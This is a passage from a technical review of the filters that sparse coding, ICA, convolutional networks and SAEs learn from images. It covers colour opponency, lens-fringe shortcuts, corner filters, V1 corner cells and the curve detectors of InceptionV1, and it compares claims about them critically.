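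The retina model also doubles the number of basis functions, and a larger set could look more evenly spread for that reason alone, but a further control makes this explanation unlikely. Unfiltered patches of 10 by 10 pixels contain 300 numbers, about as many as the 294 in the main experiment, but they scored 24.27. Patches of the same size scored 11.09 with the retina model.

It is less clear which part of the retina model matters, because the variants in the table change the make-up of the surround but don't test the centre-surround filter, the ON and OFF split and the logarithm separately. Whitening by itself should make no difference, because ICA can absorb any invertible linear step into its own weights. The gap between 32.11 and 25.58 probably comes from something else in the processing or the training.

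Kellner and Wachtler see the wider spread as closer to the cortex. This broadly fits the physiology, since V1 neurons prefer a much larger range of colours than cells in the retina or the relay to the cortex, as Li, Garg and colleagues (2022) note in *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex*. They imaged V1 in macaques and found regions where L-against-M signals overlap with S signals. Colour preferences there were roughly what a fairly linear combination of the two would give. But a nearly linear mixture of opponent inputs can produce preferences for intermediate colours without an efficient code, so the match doesn't show that V1 learned its colour preferences the way ICA does.

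The same algorithm, trained on the same photographs, can learn filters with different colours if the preprocessing differs. Anyone who claims that natural scenes "contain" two colour axes, or many, therefore has to specify the preprocessing.

### Colour fringes from the lens

A learned colour filter can also reflect a fault in the camera. Simple lenses bend different wavelengths by different amounts, an effect called chromatic aberration, so the green image may be slightly smaller than the red and blue ones. The three images line up at the centre of the photograph but become misaligned towards its borders.

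In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Carl Doersch, Abhinav Gupta and Alexei Efros trained a network on pairs of patches from the same photograph to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second one came from. They hoped the task would require the network to recognise objects and their parts. Instead, the network could use the lens's separation of green and magenta to locate each patch relative to the lens, then work out the answer from the two locations.

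A black-to-white edge, four pixels wide, shows how much information the fringe carries. If the green image shrinks by one pixel towards the centre, the same grey edge looks different in the two halves of the photograph:

| Position | Red and blue | Green | Green minus the average of red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the centre | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Left of the centre | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, −1, 0 |

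A green-magenta opponent filter responds positively on the right and negatively on the left, although the edge itself has no colour. Someone who saw only the filter might conclude that scenes contain green and magenta edges.

To confirm the explanation, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the absolute position of a single patch, and it did surprisingly well on some of the photographs. They then removed the cue, either by shifting green and magenta towards grey or by replacing two randomly chosen colour channels out of three with noise. These results show that a network can exploit colour fringes from lenses when they help with its task, but not how many of the colour filters in other networks arise from such fringes.

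Hyperspectral cameras can also produce similar fringes, because many record the wavebands one after another while leaves and clouds move. Kellner and Wachtler checked for this and found shifts of up to 2 pixels between some wavebands, but none in most cases. Their findings did not change when they corrected the shifts, or when they used a second set of images, each recorded within 15 seconds. These checks make it unlikely that their chromatic edges are recording errors, and they are worth running on any dictionary with many thin, coloured edges.

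### Colour in networks trained with labels

Networks trained with labels also learn colour filters. When Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet in 2012, they divided its filters between two processors. In the first layer, the filters on one processor mostly ignored colour, while those on the other were mostly colour-specific, and this happened in every training run. This resembles the separation between achromatic and chromatic filters that ICA finds, but in AlexNet the division between processors presumably encouraged it.

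More recently, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested how whole networks respond to colour. They trained networks to assign every pixel of an image to a category, such as a type of object. One set of training images showed city streets in daylight, another underwater scenes, and a third pets in grey. The researchers then simulated lighting changes and measured how far the colours could shift before performance dropped by a fixed amount.

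Networks trained on the street scenes tolerated a range of colour shifts that was elongated in much the same direction as the range of colours that people cannot tell from white. People notice small changes between red and green more easily than changes between yellow and blue. Daylight varies mainly between yellow and blue, so a network trained on daylight images would plausibly learn to tolerate that variation. The colours of the training images seemed to matter more than the architectural variations that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tried. But they did not examine single units, so their results do not show whether networks with this tolerance have filters that look colour-opponent.

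### What the colours of a filter are evidence of

Colour opponency in a PCA filter shows only that the colour channels were correlated. The specific colours the filter opposes are evidence about the scenes and sensors together. A tilted ICA axis is better evidence about the scenes than a principal component, because ICA does not force its axes to be at right angles.

Correlations between colour channels alone cannot explain a learned filter that resembles an oriented edge between two colours. ICA has no preferred directions to find in Gaussian data, so a stable set of chromatic edges suggests that the images contain sharp colour boundaries. Those boundaries could come from the scenes or from the lens. Training only on patches from the centres of the photographs, where the lens separates the colours least, would help to distinguish the two sources. Edges between leaves and sky should remain,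 while lens fringes should mostly disappear.

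## Corner and cross filters

Dictionaries trained on isolated patches contain mostly edges and bars. Corner and cross filters appear more often when a program learns filters that it can place anywhere in a large image, or when a second layer learns from the responses of edge filters. The shape of corner and cross filters alone doesn't justify their common name, "corner detectors", because a filter with two arms can respond as strongly to one high-contrast arm as to a whole corner.

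### Why isolated patches give mostly edges

A vertical edge can cross a patch 9 pixels wide at any of the eight boundaries between columns. Each basis function in a patch dictionary has a fixed position, so the dictionary needs several shifted copies of the same edge. With eight orientations and eight positions, edges would fill a dictionary of 64 basis functions.

In convolutional training, the program can place copies of each basis function at every position in the image. Eight basis functions would then cover all 64 cases, leaving 56 for other shapes. Real dictionaries do not divide positions and orientations so neatly, but convolutional training still frees some of their basis functions for other shapes.

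Corners are a good use of the free places in the dictionary. Suppose a corner consists of a vertical arm and a horizontal arm, two non-overlapping patterns of length 1. As with the round spot made from two crossed bars, representing the whole shape with one basis function incurs a lower penalty than using two separate edges. In a patch dictionary, adding another edge position probably reduces the total penalty more than adding a corner, because edges are much more common. When shifted copies are supplied automatically, another edge position doesn't reduce the penalty, so a corner is the better choice.

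### Convolutional sparse coding

Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, trained a dictionary in this way. Koray Kavukcuoglu gives a longer account in his doctoral thesis. For a whole image x, the method minimises

½‖x − Σ φᵢ∗aᵢ‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ| + α Σ‖aᵢ − F(wᵢ∗x)‖²

Each φᵢ is a small basis function, and aᵢ is now a map with one coefficient for every position. The star stands for convolution, which in the first term places a copy of the basis function at each position, multiplies it by the coefficient there, and adds up the copies. The second term is the usual sparseness penalty, summed over all positions. The third trains an encoder, which multiplies the image by an encoding filter wᵢ at each position and passes the result through a function F to predict the coefficients. After training, the encoder replaces the slow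 search.

During training, the search repeatedly updates whichever coefficient would change most. Basis functions now compete with shifted copies of themselves and of one another. Two 9 × 9 patterns can overlap at 17 × 17 = 289 relative displacements, so the program stores an overlap for each displacement instead of one per pair. A pixel in the middle of the image receives contributions from 81 positions of each basis function, but a corner pixel receives them from only one. This difference can make the coefficients at the border grow too large, so Kavukcuoglu reduces the weight of the border pixels.

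The experiments used two versions of F. The first is a scaled hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large inputs but rarely produces values near zero. The second is a smooth version of soft-thresholding, because ordinary soft-thresholding is flat over a wide range around zero and gives the encoder no gradient to learn from there.

Kavukcuoglu shows two dictionaries of 128 basis functions side by side. The one trained on patches contains many shifted versions of similar edges. The convolutional one covers orientations more evenly and also contains corners at various angles and centre-surround patterns, some with a double surround. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also report crosses and gratings from convolutional training, and say that patch training rarely produces anything except oriented edges. They support this with pictures but don't count how often each shape occurs. Rehn and Sommer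 got more variety from patch training by using a different penalty, which produced blobs and striped filters.

### What the filters did for recognition

To test the filters on recognition, Kavukcuoglu used Caltech-101, a set of photographs in about a hundred object categories, with 30 training images per category. Each stage of his system applied the encoder, took absolute values, normalised local contrast and averaged the responses over small neighbourhoods. A simple classifier then assigned each image a category based on the result. The first stage had 64 filters, and the second combined them into 256 features. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. All results use the tanh encoder. "Fine-tuned" means that later training with labels also adjusted the filters.

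| System | Patch training | Convolutional training |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| One stage, fine-tuned | 54.2 | 57.6 |
| Two stages | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| Two stages, fine-tuned | 65.5 | 66.3 |

The gain is clear with one stage but small with two. The two-stage convolutional results have stated uncertainties of 0.9 and 1.5 points, so the 0.8-point difference after fine-tuning could easily be chance. Kavukcuoglu suggests that fine-tuning narrows the gap because it is convolutional and may remove some of the redundancy between patch-trained filters.

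LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, report that a two-stage system with random, untrained filters did surprisingly well on the same task, reaching 62.9% accuracy, as long as it included the absolute values and the contrast normalisation. Most of the system's accuracy therefore does not depend on the shapes of the filters.

Kavukcuoglu also trained a two-stage system to find pedestrians in photographs. At an average of one false alarm per image, it missed 14.8% of pedestrians when training on labelled images started from random filters and 11.5% when it started from convolutionally learned ones. The best competing system missed 8.7%. The improvement over random filters is decent evidence that unsupervised learning helps when labels are few, but the comparison does not include patch-trained filters.

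A later comparison on small colour photographs did include them. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of ten object categories, from 74.4% to 77.6% by training the first stage convolutionally, but saw no such gain on Caltech-101. They suggest that redundant filters harm the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy more because its internal maps have fewer positions. That explanation does not involve corners, and neither group removed the corner filters to see whether accuracy fell.

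### Are shared positions enough?

Kavukcuoglu's convolutional training both shared filters across positions and greatly increased the number of coefficients. On a large image, 64 filters give about 64 coefficients per pixel, whereas 64 basis functions on an isolated 9 by 9 patch give only 64 coefficients for 81 pixels.

The convolutional form of ICA in Ballé and Simoncelli's *Learning Sparse Filter Bank Transforms with Convolutional ICA* helps to separate these changes. They whitened photographs and learned 16 filters, each 16 by 16 pixels, applied at every fourth pixel in both directions. Each filter has 16 positions per 16 by 16 area, which gives 256 coefficients for 256 pixels, so the code is complete but not overcomplete. The filters were oriented and limited in spatial frequency, and Ballé and Simoncelli report no corners.

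Their method could hardly have added corners to such a set, because it requires the filters to be orthogonal in whitened space. A corner-shaped filter of length 1 overlaps each of its arms by 0.71, so it cannot belong to the same set as both edges. Sharing positions is evidently not enough to produce corners. The code probably also has to be overcomplete, or at least allow overlapping patterns.

The same experiment gives some of the best evidence for the shifted-copy explanation. Some of the fine-grained filters looked like copies of one another shifted by less than the 4-pixel step. Where the grid was too coarse to place an edge at an intermediate position, training produced another filter for that position, as patch training does. Ballé and Simoncelli also found that the least sparse components of ordinary ICA tended to lie near the patch borders. Their convolutional version was slightly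 sparser overall, although it had 16 times fewer parameters.

*Convolutional Matching Pursuit and Dictionary Training* (Szlam, Kavukcuoglu and LeCun, 2010) presents another convolutional method, which limits the number of active coefficients directly. The algorithm finds the filter and position that best match the image, subtracts that contribution, and repeats for a fixed number of steps. To update a filter, it collects the image content that the filter has to reconstruct wherever it is active and takes the first principal component. The paper illustrates the method by rebuilding a 64 by 64 face from 40 coefficients.

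This method could provide a simple test of the capacity argument. If the argument is right, a small convolutional dictionary should contain mostly edges, and corners should appear as it grows. Szlam and colleagues print dictionaries of 8, 16 and 64 filters learned from the same photographs to show that the filters depend on the size of the dictionary. But they neither name nor count the shapes, so it is unclear from the pictures how many corners are added as the dictionary grows.

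### Two arms do not make a detector

If the encoding filter is v + h, the sum of the two arms, a corner of contrast 1 gives a response of 2, with 1 from each arm. A single vertical arm of contrast 2 also gives 2, so the response alone does not distinguish the two patches.

Changing the weights or adding a cut-off does not solve the problem. The corner v + h is halfway between the lone arms 2v and 2h, so any weighted sum of the pixels gives the corner the average of the responses to those two arms. At least one lone arm therefore produces a response at least as high as the corner's and passes any cut-off that the corner passes. This limit applies to both of Kavukcuoglu's encoders, and to each unit of a standard sparse autoencoder, when they receive these patches directly.

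Sparse inference can separate the two patches, but only if the dictionary contains the edge as well. Let the corner's basis function be 0.71(v + h), so that its length is 1, and let the cost again be half the squared error plus 0.3 times the summed sizes of the coefficients. The corner unit's response is then:

| Patch | Weighted sum v + h | Sparse code, corner only | Sparse code, corner and both edges |
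|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of contrast 1 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Vertical arm of contrast 2 | 2 | 1.11 | 0 |

In the last column, the vertical edge represents the lone arm with a coefficient of 1.7, which leaves too little residual to activate the corner. If the patch has a vertical arm of contrast 2 and a horizontal arm of contrast 0.5, the corner's coefficient is 0.53 and the vertical edge's is 1.32. The corner's coefficient depends mainly on the weaker arm, roughly as a corner detector's should. The basis function looks the same in both sparse codes, so we can't tell from its picture how the unit behaves.

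Contrast normalisation also helps distinguish a corner from a lone arm. If every patch is first scaled to length 1, the weighted sum is 1.41 for the corner and 1 for a lone arm of any contrast, so a cut-off between these values separates them. Kavukcuoglu's system normalises contrast locally during preprocessing, so his encoder may distinguish corners better than one would expect from its weights alone.

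To establish that a unit is selective for corners, an experimenter would need to present at least these stimuli:

- the complete corner at several contrasts, and each arm alone in the same place at contrasts well above the corner's
- the same two arms with a gap where they should meet
- corners of other angles and orientations
- crosses, T-junctions and curves, which contain some of the same pieces
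- spots and short bars near the point of the corner, because a unit that prefers lines that end there may respond to a corner for that reason
- the corner with light and dark exchanged, drawn as an outline and as a solid shape
- randomly chosen patches of photographs, to find out what else drives the unit

### Corners from a second layer

Corners also occur in models whose first layer contains only edges. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, trained two layers one after the other on 14 by 14 patches. Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network in which each hidden unit is either on or off, with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. An added penalty keeps each hidden unit's average activity close to a low target, 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second.

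The 400 first-layer units learned Gabor-like edges. The 200 second-layer units received the first layer's activation probabilities and learned which edges tend to occur together. Lee and colleagues drew each second-layer unit as a weighted sum of first-layer patterns, next to the patterns with the strongest weights. The drawings showed corners, junctions and edges in line with one another.

Lee and colleagues used both the drawings and their model's responses to angles made of two lines. Minami Ito and Hidehiko Komatsu had recorded how cells in V2, the cortical area after V1, respond to the same angles. Lee and colleagues first moved every stimulus across the patch to find the position that produced the strongest response, then used that position for all measurements. They also excluded units that responded most strongly to random, blurry patterns.

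Each unit's responses form a 36 by 36 grid, called an angle profile, with the orientation of one line along each axis. The strong responses form one stripe if the unit needs only one line, two stripes if either of two lines is enough, and a compact spot if the unit needs a specific pair. Lee and colleagues measured the length of a stripe by counting the stimuli that gave more than 80% of the peak response.

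In the sparse model, 17% of units responded most strongly to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of cells in V2. Without the sparseness penalty, only 2% of units did, even when the first layer had learned oriented edges. This suggests that sparseness matters for learning combinations of edges as well as the edges themselves.

The 17% is not a count of corner detectors, though, because a unit that simply adds up two arms also responds most strongly to the corner that contains both. Such a unit can also produce a compact spot in the profile. If the arms contribute equally, one arm alone gives 50% of the peak, which is below the 80% cut-off, so no stripes appear. Lee and colleagues set the stimulus contrast in advance and kept it the same for every angle. Their test shows that some units prefer corners to other angles, but it cannot distinguish a unit that needs both arms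 from one that a single strong arm can drive.

Shan and Cottrell (2013), in *Efficient Visual Coding*, used a different method to identify which of their units encoded corners. Their first layer learned 512 edge features from 16 by 16 patches. They discarded the signs of the responses, adjusted the distribution of the resulting values, and fed those from four adjacent patches into a second layer. That layer first reduced the 2,048 values to 128, mostly by grouping edges of the same orientation in a small region, and then learned 256 sparse features.

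Shan and Cottrell drew each second-layer feature as a set of short bars. Each bar's position, angle and length came from a Gabor function fitted to a first-layer edge, and its colour showed the strength of the connection. Judging by eye, they found that some features preferred the same orientation everywhere, some preferred different orientations in different places, and about 24% preferred a location but no orientation. They compared the features with another laboratory's maps of 118 V2 cells, about 70% of which had a uniform orientation preference. They call one of the remaining cells a "corner" cell.

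Shan and Cottrell provide weaker evidence than Lee and colleagues because they classified these features by their connections and report no responses to corners or lone lines. Their model also discards signs, so a feature with two differently oriented bars cannot distinguish a light corner from a dark one, or from a pair of arms with opposite contrast.

### V1 cells that prefer corners, curves and crosses

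Tang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, found cells in V1 that strongly prefer combinations of edges. The usual account of the visual cortex places edges in V1 and their combinations in later areas. The researchers used a microscope to record calcium signals, which rise when a cell is active, from the upper layers of V1 in two awake macaques. They made 9,500 stimuli by rotating 138 basic shapes and presenting them at five positions. The set contained 1,600 edges, bars and gratings, and 7,900 corners, curves, crosses and more complex patterns. One monkey saw all the stimuli and the other saw about half.

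After excluding weakly responding cells, Tang and colleagues analysed 767 cells in one monkey and 816 in the other. They classified a cell as corner-selective if every stimulus that drove it above half its maximum response was a corner or contained one. By this rule, 77 cells (about 10%) in the first monkey and 93 (about 11%) in the second were corner-selective. Another 57 and 53 cells were selective for curves. For corner cells, the best corner produced on average 3.2 times the response of the best bar, edge or grating in the first monkey and 3.5 times in the second. For curve cells, the ratios were 4.3 and 4.7.

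Complex patterns outnumbered simple ones by almost five to one, so random variation would more often make a complex pattern evoke the strongest response. But Tang and colleagues repeated each stimulus five or six times and compared every cell's selectivity with the result of shuffling the stimulus labels. More than 94% of the corner cells passed this check at p < 0.001. They also tested bars of several lengths, so the cells are unlikely to have simply preferred short lines.

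The criterion ensures that the response to the corner exceeds the sum of the responses to its arms. Tang and colleagues suggest that cells meeting it may detect specific patterns. However, a weighted sum with a cut-off can also meet it. If each arm contributes 1 and the unit subtracts a cut-off of 0.55, its response is 1.45 to the corner and 0.45 to a lone arm, a ratio of 3.2. Its response to a lone arm of contrast 2 would also be 1.45, the same as to the corner. All the stimuli were black-and-white images, so the published ratios do not rule out a weighted sum of this kind.

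A cut-off seems to matter in V1 cells. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, found that convolutional networks predicted V1 responses to a large set of complex patterns better than Gabor-based models did, and attributed this mainly to the cut-off and the convolution.

Separate evidence for crossings comes from Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who recorded V1 cells that had no preferred orientation but responded strongly to plaids, patterns made of two crossing gratings. In most cells that did prefer an orientation, adding a second grating across the first reduced the response. Units that simply add up the input along their arms would not show this reduction.

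Convolutional sparse filters were useful for modelling the cells that Tang and colleagues had recorded. In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues trained 9 by 9 filters on photographs with the method of Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. They selected 24 filters from a dictionary of 64 and used them as the fixed first layer of a network that predicts a cell's responses. They compared these with a first layer of Gabor functions in three sizes and eight orientations, which covered similar spatial frequencies.

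The learned filters gave better predictions, and the advantage was larger for cells that preferred complex patterns in Tang and colleagues' data. Wu and colleagues propose using the size of this advantage to measure a cell's complexity. Because the filters came from photographs and the responses from separate recordings, this is better evidence than visual resemblance alone. But most of the test stimuli were corners, curves, crosses and combinations of them, and the 24 filters were a selection. The result shows that these shapes are convenient for describing the responses, but it does not establish whether V1 acquired its preferences through sparse coding.

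Wu and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16 to 256 filters. Beyond a certain size, additional filters seemed to repeat existing shapes instead of adding new ones, even though convolution already supplies all the shifted copies of each filter.

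## Curve detectors in a trained image network

Curve detectors are a family of units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into object categories. Researchers have run most of the tests on them that have not been run on the corner filters. The number of curve detectors depends on the method used to count them. Researchers identified ten neurons in 2020, a larger set of SAE features in 2024, and a single continuous family in 2026.

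Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied the ten neurons, which are in a layer called 3b. A neuron here is a unit of the network itself, a filter applied at every position in the image and followed by a ReLU. Each of the ten responds most strongly to an arc at a particular orientation, although training rewarded only correct categories. Cammarata and colleagues make four claims about these neurons:

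- The curve itself drives the response, not something that tends to accompany curves.
- The response tolerates changes in radius, colour, brightness and texture.
- The neurons have no second function.
- Together they cover every orientation.

### Photographs and optimised images

When Cammarata and colleagues optimised images to activate these neurons, they always got curves, even when they rewarded variety among the images. Another kind of stimulus is therefore unlikely to activate the neurons as strongly. But optimised images don't show what causes weak responses, and that cause could be different.

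To study weak responses, *Curve Detectors* samples photographs from the whole range of responses of one neuron, number 379. It uses the values before the cut-off at zero, which also show how close an inactive neuron is to responding. Clear curves at the right orientation gave the highest values, and flat or slightly rotated curves gave weak positive ones. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

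Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the neuron's strongest responses were caused by curves in the photographs, although many of those photographs show clocks and the neuron could have been a clock detector. They made images of what each neuron in the previous layer, 3a, contributed to the value before the cut-off. That value is a weighted sum, so each neuron's contribution is exactly its output times its weight.

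Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into "curve", "imperfect curve", "opposing curve" and "unrelated", without seeing the neuron's responses. The responses separated these groups well. However, strong responses are so rare that most photographs with curves seemed to produce a weak response or none. The researchers therefore weighted each level of response by its size as well as its frequency, so that ten photographs with a response of 1,000 count as much as a thousand with a response of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

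The other 45% is a problem for the claim that the neuron has no second function. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and noisy images, because the contribution images showed faint curves that the labels had missed. But some 3a neurons that feed neuron 379 also respond to curves, so the contribution images would tend to look curved whenever it is active. Labels from a second person would be a more independent check.

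### Drawn curves, weights and a hand-built copy

When a drawing contains only a single curve, the rest of a scene cannot explain a curve detector's response. The best drawings raised the response to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour and lighting had little effect. However, some barely visible changes in orientation or curvature shifted the response by several standard deviations. Knowing that a unit is a curve detector is therefore enough to predict its response to a typical curve, but not always to a particular drawing.

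Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles, as one might to test a corner filter. The neurons responded when either arm lay along their preferred curve, and most strongly when both arms fitted it as closely as possible. Rounding off the angle raised the response further. Straight edges in a narrow range of orientations also had some effect. So an edge or an angle can partly activate these neurons, but they are not simply edge detectors.

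The claim that the neurons cover every orientation has the weakest support. In tests with drawn curves, the ten neurons leave two large gaps in coverage and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues point out that other neurons, which they call double curve detectors, respond to two different orientations and help fill the gaps.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues traced the weights back through earlier layers and found that the network builds its curve neurons from lines and edges. They then set the weights of a small artificial network by hand to build curve neurons the same way. Its units responded to drawn curves approximately as the learned neurons did, across a range of radii and orientations.

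This shows that the mechanism they describe is sufficient to produce curve responses, which a picture of a unit cannot show. But agreement on drawn curves does not guarantee agreement on photographs, where other connections in InceptionV1 could contribute. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's notes on an essay from the same project, lists one argument about what the curve neurons do for later layers: units in the next layer that detect curved shapes, such as circles, take input from them.

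### Curve features in the gaps

The essay *Zoom In* proposed that features are the basic units of a neural network, and that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. If so, a direction could represent a curve orientation that has no neuron of its own.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched for such directions by training SAEs on five early layers. The SAE for 3b covered only the branch with 5 by 5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve neurons, and it had eight times as many features as that branch had neurons. Gorton trained each SAE on about 5 billion activations, sampling ten positions from each training photograph and favouring positions with large activations.

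Gorton tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded at orientations where the neurons had left gaps. The SAE also split one of the double curve neurons, number 359, into three main features, one for each of its two orientations and a third that responded to both. When Gorton strengthened the sparseness penalty, the maximum response of the double feature fell and those of the two single features rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion that the double feature was a failure of the SAE, but it also means that the penalty, which the researcher chooses, partly determines whether one sees a double detector or two single ones.

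Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and gives examples rather than a count of all the features. A later SAE covered the whole of 3b. Even its most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights in the 5 by 5 branch, so the original SAE had missed parts of some features. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied a related method to later layers of the network and found features for animal parts and poses, but did not retest the curve features.

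The new features are good evidence that 3b contains information about the missing orientations. They are much weaker evidence that the network has a separate detector for each one. Suppose two numbers in a layer encode orientation, so that a curve at angle θ produces the activations (cos θ, sin θ). As θ goes through a full turn, these points form a circle. A direction at angle α gives the response cos(θ − α), which is highest for curves at α, so this layer contains a possible curve detector for every orientation. An SAE can only list a limited number of them. If one feature is active at a time, with the best possible coefficient, the error depends on how many features cover the circle:

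| Features around the circle | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of variance lost | 18% | 5% | 1.3% |

The sparseness penalty also favours more features, because it is smaller for one feature at 45 degrees than for a combination of features at 0 and 90 degrees, just as it is smaller for one corner pattern than for two separate edges. A large enough SAE will therefore tend to add features in any gaps on the circle, even though the layer contains only two numbers.

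### Blocks instead of single directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that this is what happened in InceptionV1. In their view, the curve neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous family, and the number of SAE features reflects the method and not the network. They propose a block-sparse dictionary, which groups its directions into blocks that switch on or off together. Ideally, it would minimise

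½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

Here D_g holds the directions of block g, and z_g holds one coefficient for each direction. This is Rehn and Sommer's hard sparseness applied to blocks instead of single units. Finding the exact minimum is again impractical, so two of the three versions that Fel and colleagues built keep a fixed number of the strongest blocks. A block's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients.

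A single block with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can represent the whole circle in the example. A curve at 45 degrees has the coefficients (0.71, 0.71), and a curve at 180 degrees has (−1, 0). The strength is 1 in both cases and indicates that a curve is present, while the two coefficients together indicate its orientation. The coefficients must be able to be negative, because with a ReLU the block could represent only a quarter of the circle. The individual directions have no meaning, since any other pair at right angles in the same plane would work equally well.

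Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data built from 128 known ingredients in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the ingredients were single directions and half were shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each example was the sum of points from four ingredients. To score a dictionary, they matched each ingredient with the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the ingredient's variance that block reconstructed. The three block-sparse versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and an SAE scored about 0.53. A calculation given the true active subspaces scored 0.99.

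The artificial data follow the block model exactly, so this test favours the block-sparse dictionaries, just as Olshausen and Field's artificial images suited sparse coding. It shows that the training can find blocks where they exist. The SAE's low score may understate how well it represents the data, because Fel and colleagues let it use only as many features for each ingredient as the ingredient had dimensions, which is two for a circle. If the SAE covers the circle with eight features, no two of them can rebuild it, even when all eight together represent it well. In their blog post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, which discusses the paper, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe SAEs as mostly fragmenting such shapes, not losing them. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* likewise describes rebuilding a shape from a group of SAE features.

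### One block for all orientations

Fel and colleagues used blocks of 16 directions on InceptionV1 and found one block that stayed active as they rotated a drawn curve through a full turn. They then split how the block's contribution changed with orientation into Fourier components, which are waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles per turn. The first three components accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

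The first component distinguishes all orientations. As a curve rotates, the second repeats every 180 degrees and the third every 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues suggest that the second explains why some curve neurons respond again after half a turn. Cammarata and colleagues had seen such "echoes" in the layers before 3b.

Fourier analysis can describe any response this way, so the higher components could in principle be noise. Fel and colleagues checked this by keeping the first component of the input, replacing the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passing the result through the same block. The table gives their percentages. I added the last row, a calculation for separate detectors, assuming that each has a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a width I chose to match the network.

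| Percentage of variance in component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First component plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Separate bell-shaped detectors | 43.4 | 30.1 | 16.4 | 7.0 |

The control convincingly rules out noise, but not separate detectors, which produce almost the same percentages as the raw network. They do so because a response confined to a narrow range of orientations always takes several waves to describe. The number of detectors and their spacing do not affect the result, because shifting a tuning curve leaves its percentages unchanged. Fel, Kowal and Byun present the higher components as a previously undocumented property of the representation. These components are real, but they may be another description of the narrow tuning that Cammarata and colleagues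 had already measured.

The block has 16 directions, enough to give each of the ten curve neurons its own. So the block could be active at every orientation even if the network does not treat the orientations as one variable.

### Separate detectors or one family

The two readings differ more in their basic unit than in their geometry. As a drawn curve rotates, the activations of ten neurons with overlapping tuning curves trace a continuous loop in the layer's activation space. One reading describes this loop as ten detectors, and the other describes it as one variable whose value is a position on the loop.

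The best argument for separate detectors is that the ten neurons are part of InceptionV1 itself, not the output of an interpretation method. The network sets each neuron's negative values to zero, so its axes matter to the computation in a way that the arbitrary axes of a block don't. Fel and colleagues explain the many curve detectors as the expected result of a penalty that assumes single directions. That explanation can account for Gorton's features, but no SAE penalty acted on the ten neurons when InceptionV1 learned them.

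The argument for treating the curve detectors as one family is stronger for the SAE features, because their number depends so much on the dictionary. Treating them as a family is also simpler, since it replaces a list of similar detectors with one variable and covers the orientations between them. Someone who looked at the detectors one at a time could miss how they are related.

Fel and colleagues also tried to measure simplicity directly on DINOv3, a newer image network trained without labels. They counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy, including the bits that identify the active parts of the dictionary. Identifying 8 active blocks among 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while identifying 16 active directions among 8,192 takes about 164. Overall, they report that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, usually with two to four directions per block.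 In the version where the encoder and dictionary were separate, however, the best block size ranged from one to three, and a block of size one is a single direction.

Most of the *Structuring Sparsity* team work at Goodfire, which sells a platform for inspecting and changing AI models and promotes "neural geometry" as a research programme. They therefore have a stake in showing that SAEs miss this kind of structure. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides a theoretical framework for the same view, but the two teams overlap heavily, so it is not independent support. On the other hand, Nick Cammarata, who led the original study of the curve neurons, co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*, and Fel and colleagues have released their code, which makes independent checks easier.

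Changing the activations would be a better test than describing them again. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example from a small network that predicts the next image of a car on a hill. The activations for different car positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along that curve, the car moved smoothly in the predicted images, but when they moved it in a straight line between the activations for two positions, some of the images were garbled.

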